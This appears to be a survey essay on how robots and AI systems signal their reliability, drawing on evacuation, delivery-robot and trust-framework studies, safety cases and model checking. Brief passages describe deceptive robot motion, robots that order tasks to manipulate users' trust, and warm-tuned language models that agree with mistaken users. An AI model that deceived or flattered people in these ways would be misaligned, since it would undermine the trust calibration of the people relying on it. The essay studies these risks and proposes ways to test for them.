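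Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, calculated movements to prevent this confusion when a robot's hand gets stuck, for example on a cup that is too heavy or a locked door handle. The program keeps the hand where it is and searches for a smooth, collision-free movement of the elbow, shoulder and base in the direction the hand would have gone. A robot that can't lift a cup raises its elbow, and one that can't push a shelf leans towards it.

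Some of the more obvious methods failed. When the program copied the joint positions of a successful lift, the elbow moved down instead of up. When it copied how the elbow and shoulder would normally move during a push, the robot swung to the left. In preliminary tests, people found the movement clearest when the robot made the attempt quickly, returned at a moderate speed and repeated the attempt.

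In the main experiment, 120 online participants watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the calculated movements, and half saw the robot repeat the failing action, which was the best existing automatic method. Participants then ranked four possible goals and five possible causes of failure. With the calculated movements, 95% ranked the right goal first, compared with 60% for the repeated failures. The right cause had an average rank of about 2 with the calculated movements and about 3 with the repeated failures. The method can't distinguish a cup that is too heavy from a robot that is too weak, so Kwon and colleagues accepted both explanations as plausible.

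Afterwards, participants saw both versions of the robot and compared them. They considered the one with the calculated movements more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to help it and to work with it in future. Both versions had failed at the same task, so the higher rating can't reflect greater ability. The rating may still be reasonable if participants valued a robot whose limits they could see. But they did not have to decide which tasks to give the robot next, which would have shown whether they had learned its limits or simply come to like it more.

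The calculation takes between half a second and a few seconds, so a robot could do it after discovering the problem. The main limitation is that it covers only a narrow range of failures. A robot can lift its elbow to show that a cup is too heavy, but it has no similar movement to show that its camera has failed to see the cup.

### Behaviour against displays

Behaviour can influence users' trust more than a display does, partly because it shows results. When a planner reports a 70% chance of escape, it is giving its own estimate, but a convoy reaching the exit is evidence that does not depend on the planner's model. Users also see behaviour continuously, whereas reading a display takes effort.

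Israelsen gives the example of the scouting robot whose explanations made no significant difference when it was always right, and suggests that its reliability overrode them. A simpler reading is that the explanations had nothing to improve because the robot's advice was always right. The drone experiment on trust cues fits Israelsen's view better. The participants who kept using automatic inspection in bad weather, despite the reliability indicator, may have been relying on their experience in good weather.

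Displays can still change what people do. The robot confidence indicator, for example, reduced both misuse and disuse. The most useful display probably covers what the user has not yet been able to observe. A supervisor who has watched 50 missions in clear weather has little need for a clear-weather success rate but needs to know how the vehicle performs in fog.

### How behaviour misleads

A run of easy tasks can hide a weakness. Suppose the supervisor thinks the escort planner is equally likely to be strong or weak. Both kinds succeed on 95% of easy missions, but on hard ones a strong planner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 40%. Ten successes on easy missions are equally likely with either kind, so they should not change the supervisor's opinion, and the expected chance of success on a hard mission stays at 65%. A supervisor who only counts successes will expect nearly 100%. But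 one success on a hard mission raises the probability that the planner is strong to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, and three raise it to about 92%.

Several biases that Israelsen lists would make this mistake more likely, such as people's tendency not to consider a situation that has never occurred. A designer can make the mistake less likely by including hard missions in the supervisor's training, in simulation if necessary, and by sorting the log of past missions by difficulty.

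The designer could also choose the order of tasks to influence trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that infers how much its human partner trusts it and accounts for how its actions will change that trust. Such a robot could do easy tasks first, so that a nervous user doesn't stop it from doing a harder one that it can handle. If the robot overestimated its ability, the same order would mislead the user, because success on the easy tasks would lead them to trust it with a hard one it might fail. A designer should test the robot's estimate of its ability on hard tasks before letting it plan around the user's trust.

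An autonomous system can also move in ways meant to mislead. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa mention ambiguous and deceptive movement as possible uses of their method, since a program that can make the right goal seem likely can do the same for a wrong one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans both legible and deliberately illegible motion for several observers at once. The escort vehicle would have a legitimate use for this, because the pursuer may be watching it too. If it swung towards the northern road to show the supervisor where the convoy was going, it would also show the pursuer. The vehicle could instead move ambiguously and send its destination to the supervisor's screen, but the supervisor would then have to trust a display that the vehicle's movements do not confirm.

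## Appearance, voice and manner

The supervisor sees what the escort vehicle looks like before it moves or reports anything. Israelsen and Ahmed describe a wheeled robot with a built-in signal meant to make its planning easier to predict. If the robot has old tyres or a large tool attached to its front, users may think it looks unsafe and trust it less, which can cancel the signal's effect.

Worn tyres grip wet roads badly, but they are little guide to how well a vehicle plans. A feature is evidence about an ability only if machines with the ability have that feature more often, or less often, than machines without it. Suppose half of all planners are good, and 30% of vehicles have worn tyres whether their planner is good or bad. A supervisor who sees worn tyres should still give the planner a 50% chance of being good. If careless owners neglect both tyres and software, so that 20% of vehicles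 with good planners and 40% of those with bad ones have worn tyres, the chance falls to one in three. Supervisors rarely know such figures, so they guess. The same reasoning applies to a robot's body, its voice and the words on its side.

### Physical presence

A robot in the room has more influence than the same robot on a screen. Bainbridge and colleagues had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either present or shown on live video. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it either way, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request when it was present. The difference remained when the researchers added 3-D information to make the on-screen robot's gestures clearer, so a poor view of the gestures does not explain it. The robot's ability does not explain it either, because both groups worked with the same robot.

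*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) cites this experiment as showing that people consider a robot more trustworthy when it is physically present. The compliance results fit that claim, but people also kept a greater distance from the robot in the room, which could be a sign of respect or of wariness.

*The benefit of being physically present* surveys 33 experiments that compared physical robots with on-screen ones or with virtual characters. Robots were more persuasive in person, and people saw them more positively. The survey covers only the direction of these effects, not their size, so designers can't use it to predict how much difference physical presence will make.

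*Please Continue, We Need More Data*, by contrast, reports no effect of a robot's embodiment. In its experiments, a robot told people to go on with a tedious task, and about half did so even after saying that they wanted to stop. The instruction to continue may be forceful enough on its own, although the result does not prove that embodiment has no effect.

The escort vehicle might ask both a passenger riding in the convoy and a supervisor watching on a screen to approve a risky route. The passenger might agree more readily because they are physically near the vehicle, although neither person knows more than the other about the planner.

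### A guide robot in a mock fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it perform badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and in some cases steered it into the wrong room first and around in a circle twice. While the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot, now lit up in red and using white "arms" as pointers, directed them to an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked doorway they had come in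 through.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it navigate badly. Thirteen is a small sample, though. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a faulty robot, everyone in a group of 13 would follow it about one time in 18. The result therefore shows that most people will follow such a robot, but it does not rule out that the robot's mistakes made some difference.

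The researchers also tested worse failures. For several volunteers the robot stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In another variant it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way, and most people still did not leave by the safe route they already knew. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 people across all the studies used the marked exit.

Appearance seems to be part of the explanation. Booth and colleagues report that several participants who knew of a simple way out said they had followed the robot because of its lit sign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' concern that participants seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" despite its errors. Muir and Moray's operators, who had read about the purpose of their automation, also began with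 faith in the system. A sign stating a robot's purpose makes it easy to assume the robot can fulfil that purpose.

But every robot in the experiment had the sign, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have followed a robot without one. People may also have followed it for other reasons. The Georgia Tech researchers think the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. Participants may also have trusted the researchers to keep them safe, as people may have done with the faulty household robot.

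The group's earlier studies in virtual environments had the opposite result: people did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in danger may shift responsibility onto the robot. The two kinds of study also differed in whether the robot was physically present, not only in how much danger people felt. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that people in emergencies tend to be confused and pliable, and react to a robot without considering its performance. Researchers therefore can't assume that laboratory results will hold in a fire.

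A later experiment supports the finding that people readily follow guide robots. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning their 112 participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it.

A robot's words can also win back trust. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, the Georgia Tech researchers had a robot apologise for a mistake, promise to do better or give people more reasons to trust it. Each method could repair trust if the robot used it when asking people to follow it again, but none worked immediately after the mistake. An apology gives people the same information about the robot's navigation at either time, so its effect must depend on more than that information.

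### A delivery robot at a locked door

Booth and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at the doors of two Harvard dormitories that required a swipe card to enter. A hidden operator controlled it. The robot said "Hello! Would you let me in?" to people as they approached, and it could get through only if someone held the door or pressed the button that opened it. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers in, and less than a week before the study began, students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

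In one version, the robot carried a transparent box of cookies bearing the name of a made-up company, Robot Grub, and added "I am making a delivery." In another, the plain robot stood inside and asked to leave. The study had 108 participants in 72 trials, some alone and some in groups:

| Robot | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped | Individuals' average trust in autonomous systems (1 to 5) |
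|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 1.80 |
| Plain, asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 | 3.10 |
| Delivery, asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 | 3.06 |

The delivery disguise raised the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%. It made little difference to groups, because most of them let the plain robot in too. Location may explain part of the disguise's success, since 9 of 10 individuals admitted the disguised robot at the second dormitory and 7 of 11 at the first, but Booth and colleagues found that their results held with the first dormitory alone.

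Reported trust was almost the same for both robots at the entrance. The question was about autonomous systems in general, so it was unlikely to detect the effect of a box of cookies. A designer relying on the questionnaire would have missed a fourfold difference in behaviour.

People had a sensible reason to treat the two robots differently. Many of those who met the plain robot said they didn't know what it was for, while almost everyone who met the other thought it was delivering cookies. A delivery explains why a robot would need to come in, but anyone could fake one by buying cookies and printing a name on a box. One group asked the plain robot whether it had a swipe card. It repeated its request without answering, and they let it in.

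Booth and colleagues go too far when they count every decision to let the robot in as overtrust. One participant let it in only to share a video of it. In 15 trials someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these they helped it anyway. These people presumably did not believe that the robot was harmless. Booth and colleagues suggest that they may have expected someone else to deal with the threat. People also let other people into secure areas. A US aviation report that Booth and colleagues cite describes undercover agents who followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts in 1999. The motive does not change the risk to the building, but it matters to a designer because a better signal of the robot's limits would not stop someone who already suspects it and opens the door.

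### Human likeness

Designers often give machines faces, names or human voices. Booth and colleagues cite an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people expected an autonomous vehicle to perform more competently the more human-like features it had, although a name and a voice do not make a car drive better.

Eileen Roesler of the Technical University of Berlin led a meta-analysis of human-like design in robots, which pooled dozens of studies with about 6,000 participants, according to IO+'s *Robots may be better than humans*. Human likeness improved how people perceived robots but not how safe they thought the robots were. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, Roesler says some findings contradict the widespread belief that human-like design is generally beneficial.

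Such an average is of limited use to a designer. It combines robots that do very different jobs, and the meta-analysis found that context matters. "Human likeness" also covers many features that may work differently. Xu et al. (2023) estimated, in two meta-analyses, how strongly individual social cues affect people's trust in social robots and their sense of being with another social being. Few experiments have used robots that look very much like people, so the pooled results provide little evidence about such robots. A better impression of a robot also does not show that people relied on it at the right times.

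### Fluent and friendly language models

Israelsen and Ahmed took their title from the film computer HAL 9000, which assures its user "very confidently" that all will be right again. HAL admits in the same speech that something has been wrong with it, but it offers only words, with no evidence that anyone has fixed the problem.

Fluent writing is some evidence that a person knows their subject. Suppose 90% of people who know a subject can write fluently about it, and 30% of those who don't. If a writer is equally likely to be either, a fluent text raises the chance that they know the subject to 75%. A language model almost always writes fluently, whether its answer is right or wrong, so its fluency is little evidence that the answer is right. Readers who judge it as they would a person will overtrust it. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues fit this account, because longer explanations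 raised people's confidence in a model's answers without helping them tell right from wrong. The experiments varied length and expressions of certainty, not warmth.

Warmth may work in a similar way. A friendly human adviser often has the listener's interests at heart, which is a reason to trust their advice. But a company can instruct a model to sound friendly whatever the company's own interests are.

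A language model's manner is also harder to study than a robot's appearance, because the same network produces the model's tone and its answers, whereas repainting a robot does not affect its motors. Training a model to sound warmer could therefore change how often it is right, for example by making it more willing to agree with a user who is mistaken. Designers need two tests. In the first, people read the same answers in warm and neutral wording, to show whether tone alone changes reliance. The second compares the accuracy of the warm and neutral models on the same questions, including some in which the user states a false belief. If reliance rises and accuracy falls, both changes make misuse more likely.

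### Using appearance to win trust

Some designers want a machine's looks to raise trust. Robinette and Howard, in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, asked how a guide robot should behave "to best increase your trust", and had 15 volunteers try two robot designs in simulated emergencies. Wagner suggests that a robot may need a commanding presence to get people to leave, and reports that people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993. But an authoritative voice is just as persuasive when it is wrong, and Wagner notes that announcements at the World Trade Center in 2001 told people to return to their desks.

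A simple model shows when such a design helps. Let c be the share of people who follow the robot, r the chance that it leads them the right way, and h the chance that people find the right way alone. Then

share who go the right way = c·r + (1 − c)·h.

Suppose people find the right way 80% of the time on their own, and a lit sign raises the share who follow the robot from 60% to 95%. If the robot is right 95% of the time, the sign raises the share who go the right way from 89% to 94%. If the robot is right 60% of the time, the sign lowers it from 68% to 61%. The sign is the same in both cases, so people in the corridor can't use it to tell how reliable the robot is.

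Such a sign is an explicit assurance, because someone designed it to affect trust. But like the "trust me" sticker, it can only raise trust, even when the robot does not deserve it.

A designer could make the sign informative by having it light up only after the robot has checked its position against a map and confirmed that the route is open, and go dark when the robot loses its way. A lit sign would then be evidence that the robot works, because working robots would show it more often. This would also fit the view of Ayanna Howard, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, that robots should reduce people's trust when that trust is harmful to them. But a robot with a faulty check would light up when it shouldn't. The robot at the dormitory door could similarly carry a credential that the door itself can verify, so that residents would not have to judge the robot by its box of cookies.

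### Finding signals that nobody intended

Israelsen and Ahmed leave open how designers can find implicit assurances and stop them from interfering with explicit ones. They recommend user studies. Israelsen had users rank features, which is a start, but the experiments above suggest a fuller method.

Designers can start by asking users what they based their judgement of the system on. Open questions are better than a list of features to rank, since a list includes only features the designer has already thought of. Booth and colleagues asked people what they thought the delivery robot was doing and why they had or had not helped it. The answers showed that the plain robot's lack of an obvious purpose put people off. Such answers are ideas to test, because someone who says they followed a robot because of its sign may have come up with that reason afterwards.

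The next step is to vary one feature while keeping the machine's performance the same. A hidden operator can keep the robot's behavior identical in each version. The delivery disguise changed both the robot's look and its words, so the result does not show which mattered. Four versions would separate them: the plain robot, one with only the box, one with only the sentence about a delivery, and one with both. With only about 20 people per version, as in the dormitory study, an experiment can detect a very large effect but may miss a modest one.

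The measure should be reliance, and the test should include the explicit assurance that the feature may cancel. Suppose supervisors review escort plans with a reported chance of escape of either 90% or 50%, and see a vehicle with new or old tyres. The made-up results below show two ways in which old tyres could matter:

| Vehicle | Approve plans reported at 90% | Approve plans reported at 50% | Difference |
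|---|---|---|---|
| New tyres | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Old tyres, first possibility | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Old tyres, second possibility | 35% | 25% | 10 points |

In the first case, supervisors are more cautious when the tyres are old, but they still use the report. In the second, the report hardly affects their decisions, the outcome Israelsen and Ahmed warn about. The average approval rate would fall in both cases, so a designer who looked only at the average would know that the tyres mattered but not whether supervisors still used the report.

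The remedy depends on whether the feature is relevant to the task. If old tyres make the vehicle slower on wet roads, the planner should include this in its estimate, and the display should show that it has. Supervisors would then have no reason to make their own deduction for the tyres. If the feature is irrelevant, like a tool the vehicle never uses on escort missions, the designer can remove or explain it, then repeat the test to see whether supervisors go back to using the report.

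The conditions of a test matter as much as its design. The guide robot's mistakes put people off in virtual studies but not in a smoke-filled corridor, so a test at a desk could have led its designers to the wrong conclusion. Booth and colleagues also accept that novelty may have made people more willing to go along with their robot, which several Harvard students stopped to photograph. If people will use a machine every day, its designer should test them again after a few weeks, when they have stopped noticing some features and may have started to notice others.

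## Other classifications of trust signals

Israelsen and Ahmed's classification is meant to help designers decide what to build and when. Other researchers have built theirs around what information a user needs, how people interpret a signal or whether it is accurate, which Israelsen and Ahmed's axes do not cover.

### Levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked out what an agent should tell the person who supervises it. They started from the idea of situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Their model sorts information into three matching levels:

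| Level | What the supervisor learns | Example from the escort vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing | "Heading for the exit by the northern road." |
| 2 | Why | "The eastern sensor has raised an alarm, and the southern road takes 20 minutes longer." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | "70% chance of escape, in about 10 minutes." |

A designer can use the levels to check a display for gaps. A screen that shows only the chance of escape covers only level 3. A supervisor who knows that engineers are testing the eastern sensor also needs the level 2 reason. Legible motion covers level 1, because it shows where the vehicle is heading but not why.

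In 2016 Mercado and colleagues tested the levels on people planning missions for several unmanned vehicles with advice from an agent. Participants performed better and reported more trust as the display covered more levels, and their workload did not rise. Each display contained everything in the simpler ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether level 3 alone would have worked as well as all three. It might have, since a confidence percentage helped people in the scouting-robot experiment about as much as the sensor readings it was based on.

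The levels describe only what an agent reports. A planner with a faulty model of the pursuer could report errors with high confidence at all three levels, and two supervisors could draw different conclusions from the same display.

### Cues and mental shortcuts

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, argue that trust depends on how a system communicates its trustworthiness as well as on how trustworthy it is. Their model, MATCH, has four parts:

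- Model attributes are what makes a system worth trusting, such as the planner's real ability to avoid the pursuer.
- Affordances are the parts of the system that can carry evidence of this, such as the screen that displays the planner's estimates.
- Cues are the pieces of information that a user might judge by, such as "70% chance of escape".
- Heuristics are the mental shortcuts people use to judge cues, such as the assumption that a system that gives precise numbers must be clever.

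The attributes cover ability, benevolent intentions and the integrity of the process that produces the output. Israelsen and Ahmed's three targets leave out intentions and integrity.

People examine a cue carefully only if they have the ability and the motivation, and otherwise use a shortcut. Whether the shortcut is sound can depend on who uses it. Many people, for example, think better of a system that agrees with them. Suppose the escort planner is equally likely to be good, choosing the better of two roads 90% of the time, or poor, choosing at random. A supervisor who also picks the better road 90% of the time will agree with a good planner on 82% of missions and with a poor one on 50%, if their mistakes are independent. Five agreements in a row then raise the chance that the planner is good from 50% to 92%. A passenger who can only guess will agree with either planner half the time,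 so five agreements are no evidence of the planner's quality.

Liao and Sundar make a similar point with an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses. They expect the app's explanations to help a doctor judge it correctly, but think a patient may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the app is competent.

They call a cue warranted if designers use it truthfully, if it reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, and if it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. A sleek screen fails the second condition. An accuracy figure may meet the second condition but fail the third if users don't understand it.

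To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar recommend cues that are expensive to produce, such as audit trails and certificates. The idea comes from evolutionary theory, where a signal stays reliable if weaker individuals lack the resources to produce it. Expense alone isn't enough, because the maker of a bad planner can buy a polished display for the same price as anyone else. A certificate that requires 20 successful missions in a row is much harder for a bad planner to earn. A planner that succeeds 95% of the time passes about 36% of the time, so its maker needs three attempts on average. One that succeeds 60% of the time would need about 27,000. Liao and Sundar accept that expensive cues may put small companies at a disadvantage.

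The 2022 paper argues for MATCH but does not test it on users. Its ratings of the diagnosis app's cues are judgements based on earlier research into particular shortcuts. Liao and Sundar advise designers to check such judgements by having users think aloud.

### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, examine where a user's judgement can go wrong. Their trustworthiness assessment model adapts psychological research on how people judge one another. People can't directly observe how extraverted a colleague is, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness and colourful clothes. Users likewise have to infer a system's actual trustworthiness, and their estimate, its perceived trustworthiness, may be wrong. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) traces the distinction between actual and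 perceived trustworthiness to a 2021 paper by Schlicker and Langer.

An accurate judgement depends on four conditions. For a warning that the escort vehicle's sensors have failed, they would be:

- Relevance: the warning is a good indication that the sensors have failed.
- Availability: the warning reaches the supervisor's screen.
- Detection: the supervisor notices it.
- Utilisation: the supervisor gives it the right weight, and expects less of the planner until the sensors recover.

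Suppose the sensors fail on 100 missions and the warning reaches the screen on 90 of them. If the supervisor notices 70% of these warnings and interprets 80% of those correctly, the supervisor reaches the right conclusion on about 50 missions. Showing the warning every time would raise this to 56, while a louder alarm that raised the share of warnings noticed to 95% would raise it to about 68. A designer who measures each step separately can see which one to improve first.

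In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, the reliability indicator was relevant and available, yet participants who got no extra cue did not act on it. They may have overlooked the indicator, or seen it and given it too little weight. A warning sound would help people who overlook it, and training would help those who give it too little weight. Schlicker and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to study what people notice.

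In this model, actual trustworthiness also depends on the user's standards. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, who both want a skin-cancer detector that is right 90% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets the first patient's standard but not the second's. The label "trustworthy AI" alone would mislead the second patient, so they recommend that such labels summarise the standards behind them.

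A label of this kind is a secondary cue, which comes from another person's or organisation's assessment instead of from the system. A colleague's remark that the escort vehicle "always gets through" is another. Secondary cues save effort but can be uninformed, incomplete or deliberately false, like the data in Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Israelsen and Ahmed's definition excludes them because it limits assurances to properties or behaviours of the agent itself.

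Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish an accurate judgement from a justified one. A supervisor who properly uses every available cue can still be wrong if the planner has a fault that no cue reveals. It would be unfair to blame the supervisor for poorly calibrated trust, and training them would not help.

The paper is conceptual and presents no data. Schlicker and colleagues concede that users may be unable to state their standards or identify the cues they used, which makes the model hard to test. The model also deals mainly with how users judge the system, and the census experiment showed that accurate judgement does not guarantee a good decision.

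### Warranted trust

Schlicker and colleagues treat a cue as relevant if it correlates with trustworthiness. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use a causal test instead. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the system can do would change the trust. They also require a contract, a statement of what the user trusts the system to do. In their example, a large budget tends to produce both a better model and a better-looking interface. But trust based on the interface is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone damaged the model.

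The two approaches classify worn tyres differently. If the tyres suggest a careless owner, and so a bad planner, they are relevant in Schlicker's sense. Distrust based on them is still unwarranted in Jacovi's sense, because repairing the planner would not change the tyres. A supervisor choosing between two unfamiliar vehicles should consider the tyres, while one who will use the same vehicle for a year needs signals that change when the planner does.

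Jacovi and colleagues mention that some people call warranted trust calibrated, but the two can come apart. Suppose a fault reduces the planner's success rate from 80% to 50%:

| How the supervisor judges the planner | Expected success before the fault | Expected success after it | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a log of recent missions | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| By the same log, but too optimistically | 95% | 65% | Yes |
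| By the polished display | 80% | 80% | No |

The second supervisor's trust is warranted but always too high. The third supervisor's trust matches the planner's ability until the fault occurs, and then becomes dangerous.

Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the system's real ability and measuring it again. The scouting-robot experiment made a similar comparison between a perfect robot and one with a faulty camera. Participants who saw the robot's confidence rated their trust in both robots almost equally, which suggests that their trust had little to do with the robot's ability. But they also succeeded on nearly all their missions with the faulty robot. If the contract was that every verdict would be right, their trust should have dropped. If it was that the robot would help them search the buildings safely, the faulty camera made little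 difference, and steady trust was reasonable. We can't tell from the ratings which contract participants had in mind.

Jacovi and colleagues argue for their definition without running an experiment. They cite two studies that found unwarranted trust, one of them among data scientists. They also hold that trust exists only when users have something to lose, so asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure it. By this standard, the census study, in which a wrong answer costs two cents, is a weak test of trust.

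### How the schemes relate to assurances

The four schemes overlap only partly with Israelsen and Ahmed's categories:

| Scheme | Explicit and implicit assurances | Level of integration |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency levels | Mainly explicit, because they sort what a designer chooses to report | Mostly towards supplemental, if the agent already has the data |
| MATCH | Both, plus evidence from outside the agent, such as reviews | No equivalent |
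| Trustworthiness assessment model | Both, plus other people's assessments | No equivalent |
| Warranted trust | Both, since either kind can lead to warranted or unwarranted trust | No fixed relation |

Supplemental assurances can produce warranted trust, even though they are not part of how the agent does its job, as integral assurances are. For example, a supervisor who only watches whether the vehicle escapes is using the most supplemental class of assurance, and their trust will still change when the planner gets worse.

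The schemes differ in what they capture about a faulty signal. Suppose a software update freezes the display at "80% chance of escape", whatever the planner calculates. Israelsen and Ahmed would still classify the display as an explicit self-assessment, because neither the designer's intention nor the display's place in the system has changed. It would count as level 3 information under the transparency levels. Under MATCH, the designer is not being deceptive, but the cue no longer leads to calibrated trust, and users who find precise numbers impressive are the most likely to be misled. In Schlicker's model, the fault lies in the cue's relevance, so the supervisor's belief is justified but inaccurate. By Jacovi's test, trust based on the display is now unwarranted. Someone would have to compare the reports with the planner's calculations or with mission outcomes to discover the fault.

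### Software that acts for its user

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) uses Schlicker's model to compare how students and employees see their university's chatbot with how they see ChatGPT. The paper extends the model beyond trust to other perceptions, such as how well users think a chatbot protects their privacy and how often they think it makes things up.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) applies the model to software that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio by itself. Trust matters more in the second case, because clients depend on decisions they can do little to influence. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. The paper's title raises the question of whether such a proof could affect how people invest without affecting how much they say they trust the software. If so, this would be another case in which people's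 questionnaire answers don't match their behaviour.

Clients learn little about an adviser's skill from its results. Suppose a good adviser beats the market in 55% of months and a bad one in 45%, and a client starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If the adviser beats the market in seven of the first twelve months, the chance that it is good rises only to 60%. Clients will therefore rely heavily on other sources, such as reviews or a certificate, and they have to judge those sources too.

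A client may trust an adviser to keep three of Jacovi's contracts: never to put more than 30% of their savings into shares, to choose good investments, and to put the client's interests above those of the company that sells the adviser. A proof could support the first contract, but not the second, or the third, which depends on the company's intentions.

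## Assurance as verification and certification

Hard assurance is evidence meant mainly for engineers and regulators, such as a proof that a robo-adviser never puts more than 30% of a client's savings into shares. Few clients would read such a proof. Israelsen and Ahmed left hard assurance out of their survey because it is used for certification, and designers seldom use it to adjust a user's trust in real time.

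Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification describes what people need. If a specification limited only an escort vehicle's chance of capture, a vehicle that never left its base would pass verification but fail validation. Certification is an authority's decision, usually after both checks, to approve the system for a stated purpose.

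### The parts of an assurance case

Engineers often present hard assurance as an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system has a stated property in a stated context. A safety case is an assurance case for safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

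A case for the escort vehicle might start from this top claim: "On the northern road network, in daylight, against one pursuer travelling at no more than 60 km/h, at most 8% of missions fail." Everything before "at most" is the context. Three sub-claims support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The pursuer captures the convoy on at most 5% of missions | A proof about a model of the road network |
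| The vehicle breaks down on at most 2% of missions | Maintenance records |
| The vehicle leaves the road on at most 1% of missions | Track tests and simulations |

The argument connects the sub-claims to the top claim. Here, the argument is that a mission can fail only in these three ways, so the failure rate is at most 5% + 2% + 1% = 8%. This bound holds even if the failures are linked, because counting a mission twice when it fails in two ways can only make the total too high. But if a misleading display can make the supervisor choose a blocked road, the list is incomplete and the 8% is unsupported, however good the evidence for each sub-claim.

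Small doubts also add up. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the three sub-claims, and 95% sure that the list is complete, may be only 80% sure of the top claim.

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, which can make them less critical of it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

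### What model checking proves

The proof in the first row of the table could come from model checking, in which a program examines every state a mathematical model can reach and works out whether a stated property holds. Suppose the convoy's route passes junction A and then junction B. A pursuer who heads for A has a 3% chance of catching the convoy there and, if that fails, a 2% chance of catching it at B. A pursuer who goes straight to B has a 4% chance.

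For each state s, the program calculates the highest chance of capture, x(s), that any choice by the pursuer can produce:

x(s) = max over choices a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × x(s′).

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after choice a, and x is 1 once the pursuer has caught the convoy and 0 once the convoy has escaped. The chance of capture is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, or 4.94%, if the pursuer heads for A, and 4% if it goes straight to B. The highest chance is therefore 4.94%, which proves that the 5% limit holds for every choice the pursuer has in the model.

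Testing cannot establish this, because its results apply only to pursuers who behave like those in the tests. If the convoy escaped on 59 test missions in a row, engineers could be 95% confident that the capture rate against such pursuers was below 5%. The model checker also covers choices that no test pursuer made, and it identifies the pursuer's most dangerous choice, which trainers could add to the supervisor's simulator.

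However, the proof applies only to the model. If the pursuer's chance at A is really 4% instead of 3%, the total becomes 5.92% and the limit no longer holds. The vehicle's software must also behave as the model describes, and the property must capture what the user cares about; here, a convoy that escapes with a wounded passenger counts as a success.

Models also have to be small enough to check. If the vehicle and the pursuer can each be at any of 30 junctions, and ten sensors can each be on or off, the model has 30 × 30 × 2¹⁰ = 921,600 states. Ten more sensors would raise the number to over 900 million. Engineers therefore simplify the model, for example by leaving out the weather, and the assurance case has to justify each simplification.

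### A pursuer faster than the proof allows

Suppose two sensors 5 km apart detect the pursuer four minutes apart, so it must have averaged at least 75 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it assumed a top speed of 60 km/h and does not apply to this mission. The risk of capture could be 6% or 60%. The certificate is therefore no reason to approve the plan, but that does not mean the plan is bad.

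If engineers had modelled the faster pursuer, they might have found a 20% chance of capture at A and, if capture was avoided there, a 15% chance at B. The total chance of capture would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 32%, leaving a 68% chance of escape. That is below the supervisor's 75% threshold, so they should reject the plan.

The planner's own confidence report may not help. If the planner's designers used the same model, the report will still show about a 95% chance of escape. The supervisor might take its agreement with the certificate as independent confirmation, although both depend on the same false assumption.

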